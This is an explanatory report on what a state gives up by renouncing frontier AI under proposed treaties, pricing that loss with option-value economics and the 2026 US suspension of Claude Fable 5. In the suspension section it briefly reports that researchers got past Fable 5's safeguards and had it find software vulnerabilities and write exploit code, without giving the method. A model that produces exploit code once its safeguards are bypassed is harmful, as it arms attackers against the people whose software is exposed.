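# What a state gives up by renouncing frontier AI, and how to price it

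## What exactly does a state give up when it renounces frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, most in the United States and China. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international agreements under which states would refrain from building such systems, and some of the proposals offer signatories something in return. A *renunciation* is a state's binding commitment not to develop frontier AI, either for a fixed term or permanently.

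Proponents of these proposals worry more about future AI systems than about today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. OpenAI aims to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that performs at human level in every cognitive domain, and superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans in all of them.

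### What frontier development involves

Companies train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), on specialised chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times more. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. The 2024 projections were that this would take tens of millions of chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, five gigawatts of power (roughly what a city of a million people draws) and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment.

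Skilled AI researchers are scarcer than the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total. They also cite David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a giant computing budget.

A single large training run doesn't keep a state at the frontier, because the frontier moves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a developer that trained one excellent model and then stopped would fall behind the frontier within a year or so. A state that wants to own frontier AI therefore has to keep paying for it. Renouncing saves that money, and any estimate of the loss has to subtract the saving.

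### What the proposals would forbid

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published the most detailed draft in November 2025. It would bind every state, under the leadership of the United States and China, until AI development no longer looks catastrophically dangerous. They think that could take decades. These are its main terms:

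| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions (medical technology, self-driving vehicles) |
| Further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
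| Research that advances general AI capability | Prohibited |
| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) | Only at declared sites open to inspection |
| Running existing models | Still allowed, on monitored chips if the cluster is large |

The ban starts well below the frontier. GPT-4, released in 2023, used twenty times the permitted maximum of training compute, according to Belfield's figure. Even a national laboratory with no hope of catching the leaders would have to stop, or train only models of a size that the leaders surpassed years ago. The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training, because sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

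A second proposal would halt new frontier training for perhaps ten years by having manufacturers switch to chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. More than two dozen researchers published it as a working paper in October 2026, and two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under this proposal too, a signatory could keep using existing models.

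Under Belfield's milder plan, only countries whose domestic AI regulation passes international inspection could import the most advanced chips, and a joint project of the United States and its allies could take over frontier training. An allied government would then give up its own project but take part in the joint one, so it would lose much less than if it gave up frontier AI altogether.

These texts also differ in how a state can leave, which matters a lot for the price. Finke recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation specifies the conditions for relaxing the limits, plus a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far, so a signatory could respond if an outsider began to build. If a treaty has no exit terms, Finke points out, the Vienna Convention on the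 Law of Treaties generally doesn't let a party leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

### The same signature, for different states

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses the term "frontier AI states" for countries that host the companies developing the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the report, in January 2025 these were chiefly the United States and China. Companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing the frontier and could eventually reach it, while other countries had no contender.

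When a state with a frontier developer renounces frontier AI, it ends development that is already under way. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead and damage to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their own draft. The data centres would keep some value, since they could go on running existing models.

A state whose national developer lags behind the frontier gives up a programme that might never have reached it. The state has committed teams, chips and public money to the programme, but its chance of catching up is hard to value. Most of the difficulty in pricing renunciation comes from states in this position.

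A state with no frontier AI developer gives up little beyond the right to start frontier development. Under the 2025 draft, though, a university with a few racks of modern chips would have to move them to a declared site and admit inspectors, and its medium-sized training runs would need the consent of two foreign governments.

An invented country, State M, helps put numbers on what a state gives up. It is middle-sized, with an economy of $1 trillion a year and a national AI developer a couple of years behind the leaders. All its figures are illustrative.

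### Compared with what?

A state that doesn't build frontier AI can usually still have *access*, meaning the use of frontier AI that someone else builds and controls. State M's loss is therefore usually the difference between building frontier AI and having access to it, rather than between having frontier AI and having none. In January 2025, OpenAI withheld ChatGPT from only seven United Nations member states and parts of Ukraine, by Dennis and colleagues' count. Clare, Manning and Dennis add, in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, that users in over 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling quickly.

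Suppose State M is asked to renounce frontier AI for ten years. Over that decade, its own frontier systems would bring $260 billion in benefits and cost $40 billion to build, assuming, generously, that the national programme is certain to succeed. Buying access instead would bring $200 billion after paying the suppliers. The loss from renouncing is then 260 − 40 − 200, or $20 billion. Leaving out bought access and the cost of building would give a figure of $260 billion, thirteen times the actual loss.

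That $20 billion is State M's *reservation price*, the smallest benefit for which it would willingly renounce. Now bring in a payer, say a coalition led by the United States, to which State M's abstention is worth $30 billion. Any payment between $20 billion and $30 billion leaves both of them better off than no deal, and that interval is the *bargaining range*. If the abstention were worth only $15 billion to the coalition, there would be no range and no bargain, however skilled the diplomats. (These figures are illustrative too.)

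The payment a state would accept is a good measure of its loss only if it signs willingly. The 2025 draft would deny advanced chips to states that stay outside it, and it allows for sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against states that pursue superintelligence anyway. A government facing those threats might sign for far less than $20 billion, or for nothing, because refusing would no longer preserve the future it wanted.

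If every state stops at once, State M also loses the better foreign models it would have bought in 2030 or 2035. But it would lose those even if it didn't sign, as long as the leading AI states did, so the price of its own signature doesn't include that loss.

### The parts of the loss

A finance ministry would first count the industrial losses: the developer's profits, the tax on them, the skilled jobs, and whatever knowledge would spread from the developer to the rest of the economy. The state would keep some of this, because firms that build products on foreign or existing models could carry on, and the 2025 draft deliberately allows specialised AI.

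Security is harder to compensate for. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states may use their control of the technology to extract concessions, as countries with oil or financial infrastructure do today. They also warn that if a frontier state promises benefits as compensation and later withdraws them, the recipient may end up more dependent and more exposed than before. For State M, bought access may therefore be worth less than the $200 billion in the example, because the seller can end it. The *ownership premium* is what a state gains from building and controlling frontier AI beyond what access would give it, and security makes up much of that premium.

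Prestige is surely part of what a state gives up. Dennis and colleagues note that American and Chinese leaders have both declared global leadership in AI a national priority. Nobody seems to have a method for pricing the loss of prestige, and a government has good reason to exaggerate it.

The state also gives up at least part of its right to decide later. State M may not want a frontier programme today, but in five years the technology may be cheaper, more important, or more dangerous to lack. Economists call the right to invest later, without an obligation to do so, a *real option*, and it has value even if the holder never uses it. Finke expects governments' views of AI to change faster than their views in other policy areas, and infers that they will want a plausible way out of any agreement. A four-month exit clause preserves much of the option, while a permanent ban removes nearly all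 of it. For a state with no developer, the lost option is almost all that a permanent ban takes away.

### What the literature offers in return

Researchers have mostly discussed compensation as part of benefit sharing, meaning efforts to spread the gains from AI across borders. Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for benefit sharing into three groups. The first is faster growth in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination for those countries, the capacity to develop and regulate technology on their own terms. The third is geopolitical, and paying for restraint belongs here. A frontier state shares benefits to win partners, strengthen collective security, draw others into safety agreements, or make them less inclined to race.

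In return for renunciation, a frontier state can share the resources for building AI (chips, data, training for engineers), access to finished systems, or money. Chips that can train models are ill-suited as a reward for promising not to train them. Dennis and colleagues cite modelling work in which sharing technology can narrow the gap between leader and laggard, and so tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have skipped. Access costs the payer little, but a country that could have bought it anyway gains only the discount. Money avoids both problems but does nothing for self-determination.

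Dennis and colleagues argue that a state offered credible benefits may gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky winner-takes-all race. This describes a reservation price, but neither their discussion of motives nor the GovAI summary includes an estimate of the forgone option's value. The only sum they mention in connection with an existing scheme is the $100 million that the United States pledged for AI capacity and access in developing countries. That would buy about 3,200 H100s at the 2025 draft's chip prices, and it was not a payment for giving anything up.

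Scher and colleagues discuss inducements in only one sentence, suggesting security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, before turning to sanctions. Belfield relies on access to chips. Finke comes closest to a method. He describes a model that would treat the main states as rational actors with quantified beliefs about the risks, the benefits and their chances of getting there first, but he sets it aside for simplicity.

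### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are nowhere near such a bargain, and none of the US-Chinese steps described here limits what either country may build. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models. After the meeting, he said they had agreed that humans should always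 take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to slow frontier AI development, but even he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

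States are being offered some benefits without having to renounce frontier AI. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi Jinping has promised to help developing countries with their AI capabilities and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The report doesn't mention any demand that they give something up in return, and a country has no reason to sign a renunciation to get help it can have anyway. No news report found up to 1 December 2026 describes a state being offered payment to renounce frontier AI.

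## How do you price a right that may never be used?

The estimate that State M would lose $20 billion by renouncing frontier AI was based on a known value for the technology, which a real government wouldn't have. Frontier AI might determine which countries are rich and secure, or it might end up like cloud computing, which most countries are content to rent. A government that hasn't renounced can wait to find out, and the ability to wait is part of what it would be selling.

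So State M needs new figures, again illustrative. Building frontier AI now costs it $60 billion. There is a 0.2 chance that frontier AI proves decisive, in which case owning it is worth $400 billion more to State M than having access. Otherwise owning it is worth only $20 billion more. State M will soon learn which is the case, whether or not it builds. To keep the sums simple, we assume that any attempt to build succeeds and that a dollar in ten years counts as much as a dollar today.

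If State M builds immediately, its expected gain is 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 20 − 60, or $36 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses only this figure. Because it is positive, the analyst recommends building and puts the cost of renouncing at $36 billion.

State M can do better by waiting to learn whether frontier AI proves decisive and building only if it does. Its expected gain is 0.2 × (400 − 60), or $68 billion. A permanent renunciation therefore costs State M $68 billion, even though there is an 80% chance it would never have built anything. The extra $32 billion is the value of flexibility. It equals the 80% chance of avoiding a bad purchase multiplied by the $40 billion State M would lose by spending $60 billion on something worth $20 billion.

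The cost-benefit estimate is even further off when frontier AI is less likely to prove decisive. Suppose the chance is only 0.05. Waiting would still be worth 0.05 × $340 billion, or $17 billion. But building at once would lose $21 billion on average, so a finance ministry might wrongly conclude that the country could renounce for free.

### Forests, canals and factories

Environmental economists worked out this argument for a different kind of loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied irreversible choices. The usual example is a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. It knows roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied most of the species in it. If the government waits, it can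 still clear the forest once it knows more, whereas clearing it now would leave no way to act on anything learned later. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision *quasi-option value*.

According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting has value only if the decision is irreversible, its results are uncertain, and the uncertainty shrinks with time. If State M would know no more in five years than it knows today, it would gain nothing by waiting, and its price would fall back to $36 billion.

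State M has two irreversible moves. It can build, spending $60 billion on chips and staff that it can't fully recover, or it can permanently renounce the right to build. The OECD chapter describes a similar pair in climate policy, where a government can't recover money spent on cutting emissions and can't reverse the warming if it delays. If State M neither builds nor renounces, it keeps both options open, so waiting may be sensible even if it looks indecisive.

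Financial economists reached the same idea from share options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and its holder can let it lapse if the share does badly. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which spread the approach widely, treats an investment opportunity the same way. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the book's simplest example, in which a firm can build a factory that makes one widget per period forever. The price of widgets will rise or fall next period and then stay constant. If the firm waits, it loses one period of sales but can decide not to build if the price falls.

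When the firm invests, it also uses up its option, and Dixit and Pindyck count the lost option as part of the cost. By that accounting, State M should wait, because building at once would bring an expected $96 billion before costs but cost $128 billion, made up of $60 billion in money and an option worth $68 billion.

Fisher argued that his own quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value were the same thing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reports that later work by Mensink and Requate showed they can differ, and gives exact definitions:

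- Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with the news, minus the value of waiting without it.
- The Dixit-Pindyck value is the value of the best plan when State M can wait, minus the value of the best plan when it must build now or never.

In State M's base case, the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value are both 68 − 36, or $32 billion. They differ when delay is costly. If State M loses $10 billion whenever it builds late, waiting is worth $66 billion with the news and $26 billion without it. The quasi-option value is then 66 − 26, or $40 billion, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 66 − 36, or $30 billion. The price of a permanent renunciation is $66 billion, the whole value of State M's best plan, so a negotiator who offered only the "option value" from a consultant's report would offer far too little under either definition.

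### Why more uncertainty means a higher price

Uncertainty makes an option more valuable, even though people usually pay less for a risky asset. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) explains that the holder doesn't invest after a bad surprise, so a very bad one hurts no more than a mildly bad one, while a very good surprise brings more than a mildly good one.

In the illustrative table below, the gap between State M's two outcomes varies, but the average gain from ownership, before building costs, stays at $96 billion. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

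| Gain if AI is decisive (chance 0.2) | Gain otherwise (chance 0.8) | Build now | Best plan if State M can wait | Value of flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 96 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 160 | 80 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 400 | 20 | 36 | 68 | 32 |
| 480 | 0 | 36 | 84 | 48 |

A cost-benefit analyst would give all four cases the same value. Uncertainty raises the price of the right only when new information could change the state's decision. The 160/80 case is uncertain too, but flexibility adds nothing to its value because State M would build no matter what it learned.

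McDonald and Siegel worked out the case in which a project's value moves up and down continuously, as a share price does. Let V be the present value of the benefits, F the fixed cost of building, r the interest rate, α the expected growth rate of V and σ² the variance of its growth. The investor should wait until V reaches a threshold C, and until then the option is worth X:

C = F × ε / (ε − 1)

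X = (C − F) × (V / C)^ε

where ε is the positive solution of r = ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε.

If r and σ² are both 0.02 and V has no trend, ε is 2 and C is twice F, so the investor should wait until the benefits are double the cost. A project whose benefits equal its cost has a net present value of zero, yet the right to undertake it is worth 25 cents for each dollar of building cost. With a variance of 0.04, which McDonald and Siegel give as the stock market's, the right is worth 34 cents. In the published article, McDonald and Siegel (1986) also found that waiting for benefits of twice the cost can be optimal when investors are risk-averse but well diversified.

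Risk aversion can reverse the effect of uncertainty, though. Investors demand a higher return from a project whose value rises and falls with the market, and McDonald and Siegel found that more variance can lower the value of an option on such a project. For a project that pays off when the market does badly, risk aversion strengthens the usual tendency of variance to raise the option's value.

State M could be in either position. If frontier AI proves decisive in a decade when every country prospers, the $400 billion arrives when State M needs it least. If decisive AI owned by other countries would ruin State M's industries, having its own would work like insurance, and a cautious government would want more than $68 billion to give it up.

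### How much of the option does a ban buy?

McDonald and Siegel's formula covers a right that never expires. They note that a patent with an end date is worth less than a perpetual one, and that there is generally no simple formula for the value of an expiring right. A temporary ban is the reverse case, since State M loses its right and later regains it. Its loss depends on how much of the prize is left when the ban ends.

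Suppose, again for illustration, that the $400 billion would come in evenly over twenty years, at $20 billion a year. After a ten-year ban, State M would know whether frontier AI was decisive. If it was, State M could still spend $60 billion to build it and collect the remaining $200 billion. The option to do so is worth 0.2 × 140, or $28 billion, today. The ten-year ban therefore costs State M 68 − 28, or $40 billion, of the option's value.

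| Type of ban | What State M would need today |
|---|---|
| Permanent | $68 billion |
| Five years, then free to build | $20 billion |
| Ten years, then free to build | $40 billion |
| Ten years, renewable only with State M's consent | $40 billion, plus a new price at renewal |
| Ten years, with an even chance that others extend it permanently | $54 billion |

Each extra year of the ban costs State M $4 billion until year seventeen. By then the remaining benefits only just cover the cost of building, so a seventeen-year ban costs State M as much as a permanent one. If the technology matures quickly, a state that signs a temporary treaty may give up the full value of its option to build.

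The renewable ban looks cheap because it defers part of the payment. At the end of the first term, State M would renew for nothing if frontier AI had proved unimportant and would demand $140 billion if it had proved decisive. A payer that buys one term at a time therefore takes the risk that frontier AI will prove decisive.

Who controls the renewal matters as much as the length of the term. If the new organisation that Finke proposes could keep the limits in place without State M's consent, State M's price would be between $40 billion and $68 billion, depending on how much the state trusted that organisation. A right to withdraw early would lower the price.

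### Market formulas or decision trees?

The formulas for pricing options on shares work because a trader can copy an option's payoff exactly by holding the right number of the underlying shares and borrowing part of the money. The option must cost the same as this copy, or somebody could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. The trader doesn't need to estimate the chance that the share will rise, because its market price already reflects it.

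Celiktas (2016), in *Real Options in Defense R&D*, argues that this trick fails for military research because no traded asset behaves like a half-finished weapon and most of the risks are specific to the project, such as whether the scientists can solve the problem. He recommends decision trees instead, in which the analyst draws each choice and chance event as a branch, attaches probabilities and payoffs, and works backwards to find the best choice at every fork. State M's $68 billion comes from a small tree of this kind.

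In his master's thesis, Celiktas, then a captain in the Turkish army, applied the method to three American military research programmes. He valued the option to defer a project on radio communication in crowded or hostile conditions, the option to abandon an unmanned vessel for tracking submarines, and the option to expand a programme for automating work in aircraft cockpits. Including these options raised the value of the projects. The cases are deliberately simple, so they show that the method is workable but not that it has saved defence ministries money.

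Celiktas's reasons for using options in defence apply well to frontier AI. Military projects can take ten to twenty-five years from planning to deployment, and a sensible plan can become obsolete long before the end. Standard calculations assume that the manager won't change the plan after approving it. He cites earlier work suggesting that this assumption leads ministries to undervalue research projects and turn them down.

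The case for a tree is even stronger for State M. No traded asset tracks the value of State M's security. The share prices of AI companies reflect the profits that investors expect from selling AI, and State M would pay some of those profits as a buyer of access. McDonald and Siegel's formula also assumes that value changes gradually, with a constant variance, whereas State M is waiting for one piece of news that could multiply the value of ownership by twenty.

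The drawback of a tree is that somebody has to supply the probabilities. State M's 0.2 doesn't come from a market, and a minister who wanted a bigger payment could easily find an adviser who believed in 0.4. But the market formula also requires a guess, about the variance of something nobody trades, and outsiders would find that guess much harder to challenge than a stated one-in-five chance.

### When rivals don't wait

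Unlike a shareholder with a call option, State M has to worry that somebody else will exercise its option first. McDonald and Siegel discuss an innovator whose project suddenly becomes worthless because a competitor brings out a better product while the innovator delays. In their model, a yearly chance of such a loss has the same effect as adding that chance to the interest rate. With their base figures, a 5% yearly risk of being shut out would cut the option's value from 25 cents to about 14 cents per dollar of building cost, and the investor should build when benefits reach about 1.5 times the cost instead of twice the cost.

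State M's price for renouncing depends on how much of the $400 billion it could still get as a latecomer. If it could get more than $240 billion, waiting is better than building at once. If it could get less, it should build at once, and its price is $36 billion. Losses from delay can therefore lower the price from $68 billion to as little as $36 billion, provided that nobody else's programme reduces what State M gains by building at once.

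That last condition often fails, because rivals respond to one another. Economists call models that combine the value of waiting with this kind of rivalry *option games*. Suppose a similar country, State N, faces the same choice. If only one of them builds early and frontier AI proves decisive, the early builder gets the full $400 billion and the other arrives too late for building to be worthwhile. If they build at the same time, each gets $230 billion. The $20 billion gain in the other case doesn't change. These are State M's expected gains (all illustrative), and State N's are the mirror image:

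| | State N waits | State N builds now |
|---|---|---|
| State M waits | $34 billion | $0 |
| State M builds now | $36 billion | $2 billion |

Whatever State N does, State M gains $2 billion more by building now than by waiting, and the same holds for State N. Both therefore build and end up with $2 billion each, when waiting would have given them $34 billion each. State M's right to build, worth $68 billion when it had no rival, is worth almost nothing in this race. If State M expects State N to build regardless, it should be willing to renounce for slightly more than $2 billion. This result depends on a narrow margin, however. If building together were worth $250 billion each, State M would do better to wait if it expected State N to wait, but would still build if it expected State N to build.

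Delay can also make building more expensive. According to projections in Belfield's paper, the cumulative investment needed by 2030 is in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a fixed cost of $60 billion is optimistic for a state that waits. But even if the cost doubled to $120 billion, the value of waiting would only fall from $68 billion to $56 billion, because State M would have just a one-in-five chance of paying it. If building late also reduced what State M could capture to $300 billion, waiting would be worth $36 billion, the same as building at once.

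McDonald and Siegel let the cost of building fluctuate too. The investor should then decide when to build by looking at the ratio of benefits to cost rather than the difference between them. If the cost of building frontier AI rises in step with its value, the ratio hardly changes, and there is less to gain by waiting.

A state can also build in stages. Majd and Pindyck (1987) found in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* that the simple net-present-value rule can lead to gross over-investment in projects that take time to complete. Suppose State M spends $30 billion now and the other $30 billion only if the news is good. Its expected gain is 0.2 × 340 − 0.8 × 30, or $44 billion. That is less than it would get by waiting if waiting were free, but more than it would get by committing all $60 billion today. If a rival is moving quickly, a half-built programme may be the best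 choice, and a state that has one will ask to be paid for it.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. State M can learn much by watching the leading states, but it may have to build something to learn how well its own engineers would do or what its own army would use the systems for. To the extent that it has to build to learn, waiting is worth less than $68 billion.

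These refinements may matter less than the basic figures. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the compensation they wanted for deciding now, instead of learning for another year, was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. For State M, the price depends heavily on the basic figures. The price of a permanent renunciation is $68 billion if frontier AI has a 0.2 chance of proving decisive and ownership would be worth $400 billion in that case. Halving the chance lowers the price to $34 billion, while doubling the value of ownership raises it to $148 billion.

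## What does owning frontier AI give a state that buying access does not?

State M's ownership premium, the extra value of owning frontier AI over buying access, has so far been an assumption. To estimate it, a finance ministry would have to assess industry, security and prestige separately, because each needs different evidence and money makes up for some losses much better than others.

### Industry

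Most of the gain from an invention goes to the people who use it. In the 2004 working paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations. He used American data from 1948 to 2001 to measure how far productivity gains became profits instead of lower prices. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gain at first, then lost about a fifth of that extra profit each year.

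Suppose State M's developer builds models that create $100 billion of value a year worldwide. At Nordhaus's rate, the developer keeps $2.2 billion and about $98 billion goes to users. If a fifth of the users' gains arise in State M, the country gets about $20 billion a year from using AI, and it would get the same if the developer were in California. Owning the developer adds $2.2 billion a year, or $22 billion over a decade. This figure already allows for the cost of building the models, because Nordhaus counted only profits above the ordinary return on investment. State M's entire loss in the first example was about the same size, so it included nothing for security or prestige.

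The 2.2% may be too low for frontier AI, though, because Nordhaus averaged over the whole business economy, where most firms have many competitors, while only a handful of companies sell frontier models. Investors valued Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If that were 2.2% of the value its models will create, the total would be about $44 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. Either investors expect Anthropic to create that much value, they expect it to keep far more than 2.2%, or they are overpaying. If State M's developer could keep 20%, its profits would be $200 billion over the decade instead of $22 billion.

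Developers' revenues can't settle the question, because so much of the money goes to expenses. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed by May to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Anthropic needs $15 billion of revenue a year to cover that contract alone. That sum is nearly seven times the profit in State M's example, but none of it is profit.

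A developer that lags by a couple of years, like State M's, may not make even the 2.2%. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, an essay on AI policy for middle powers, calls model-building a low-margin, winner-takes-all part of the industry. If a follower's costs stay at a fixed percentage of the leaders' costs while most of the revenue goes to the leaders, the follower loses more money every year. AI Frontiers points out that Meta planned $125 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and that as of June its models still didn't match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. So the industrial part of the premium may well be negative for a laggard.

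The lost tax on profits is part of the lost profits, so a ministry shouldn't count it twice. With a 25% tax rate, State M's treasury would lose $0.55 billion of the $2.2 billion a year and shareholders would lose the rest, but State M can ignore the losses of foreign shareholders. Emigrating researchers are a separate loss. If 1,000 of them left, and each would have paid $300,000 a year more in tax than the state spent on them, the treasury would lose another $0.3 billion a year (again illustrative). A real government could get a better figure from the tax records of engineers who left earlier.

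Knowledge also spreads from a developer to nearby firms, usually when its employees change jobs. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013) that the social returns to American firms' research were at least twice the private returns. If spillovers in State M matched the developer's profits, they would add $2.2 billion a year. But local firms can learn from foreign models too. Lovable, a Swedish company, built its product on American models, as did leading AI adopters in Canada and India.

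Money can replace nearly all of the industrial loss, since most of that loss is financial. Compensation would still create a domestic difficulty, because the treasury would receive it while researchers and shareholders would bear much of the loss.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A state that buys access depends on its supplier and on the supplier's government. Leicht describes three levels of risk: the supplier may raise prices, it may ration supply when computing power is short, or the buyer may lose access altogether. He considered a full cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. In June 2026, the United States ordered such a cut-off for two models.

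On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. These details come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter that threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

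Lawyers call such an order an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses it to tell a single company, privately, that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner.

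Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
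| 1 July | Users worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about foreign partners |

The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Cyber defenders in allied countries also lost access. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days.

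The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

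Days after the order, Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that the government had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons, had used export controls because they were the strongest tool available, and had not seriously considered its allies. Kessler's testimony fits the last claim fairly well. He said the letter had gone through no interagency review, and that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State Department, which deals with allies. Officials at Commerce may still have considered them. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos were also all American.

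Leicht's account of the motive is less certain. The letter cited rules about foreign military intelligence, and the administration said it feared that hostile actors would bypass the safeguards. Formally, the order applied only to foreigners, and Anthropic cut off Americans too because it couldn't tell them from foreigners. But AI Frontiers suggests the government may have used export controls because it wanted to block Fable for everyone, which is close to Leicht's view.

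### What a cut-off does to the price

The suspension gave foreign governments a reason to value ownership more highly. Leicht argues that if the best systems bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and no ally can truly rely on Washington to supply them, any reasonable country would want its own frontier AI, however high the cost. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can disconnect infrastructure they control at any moment, and the European Commission cited the suspension as a reason to strengthen technological sovereignty.

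A short suspension could raise State M's price by making a longer one seem more likely. In this illustration, State M gains $20 billion a year from access, so losing all of it for eighteen days would cost about $1 billion. It should worry more about losing access for a whole year. If it put the chance of that at 1% a year, the expected loss over a decade would be $2 billion. If the events of June led it to raise that estimate to 10%, the expected loss would be $20 billion, almost as much as the industrial profits, and a sensible buyer would pay more for insurance.

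But a state can also insure against losing access by turning to open models or rival suppliers. If a near-frontier open model could preserve 80% of what State M gets from access, the $20 billion would shrink to $4 billion. AI Frontiers predicted that the suspension would do only modest harm in Europe, partly because a comparable American rival, GPT-5.5, was still available and open models were only months behind. The Korea Times (2026) similarly argues that restricting any one frontier model loses much of its strategic value if a government can switch easily between several.

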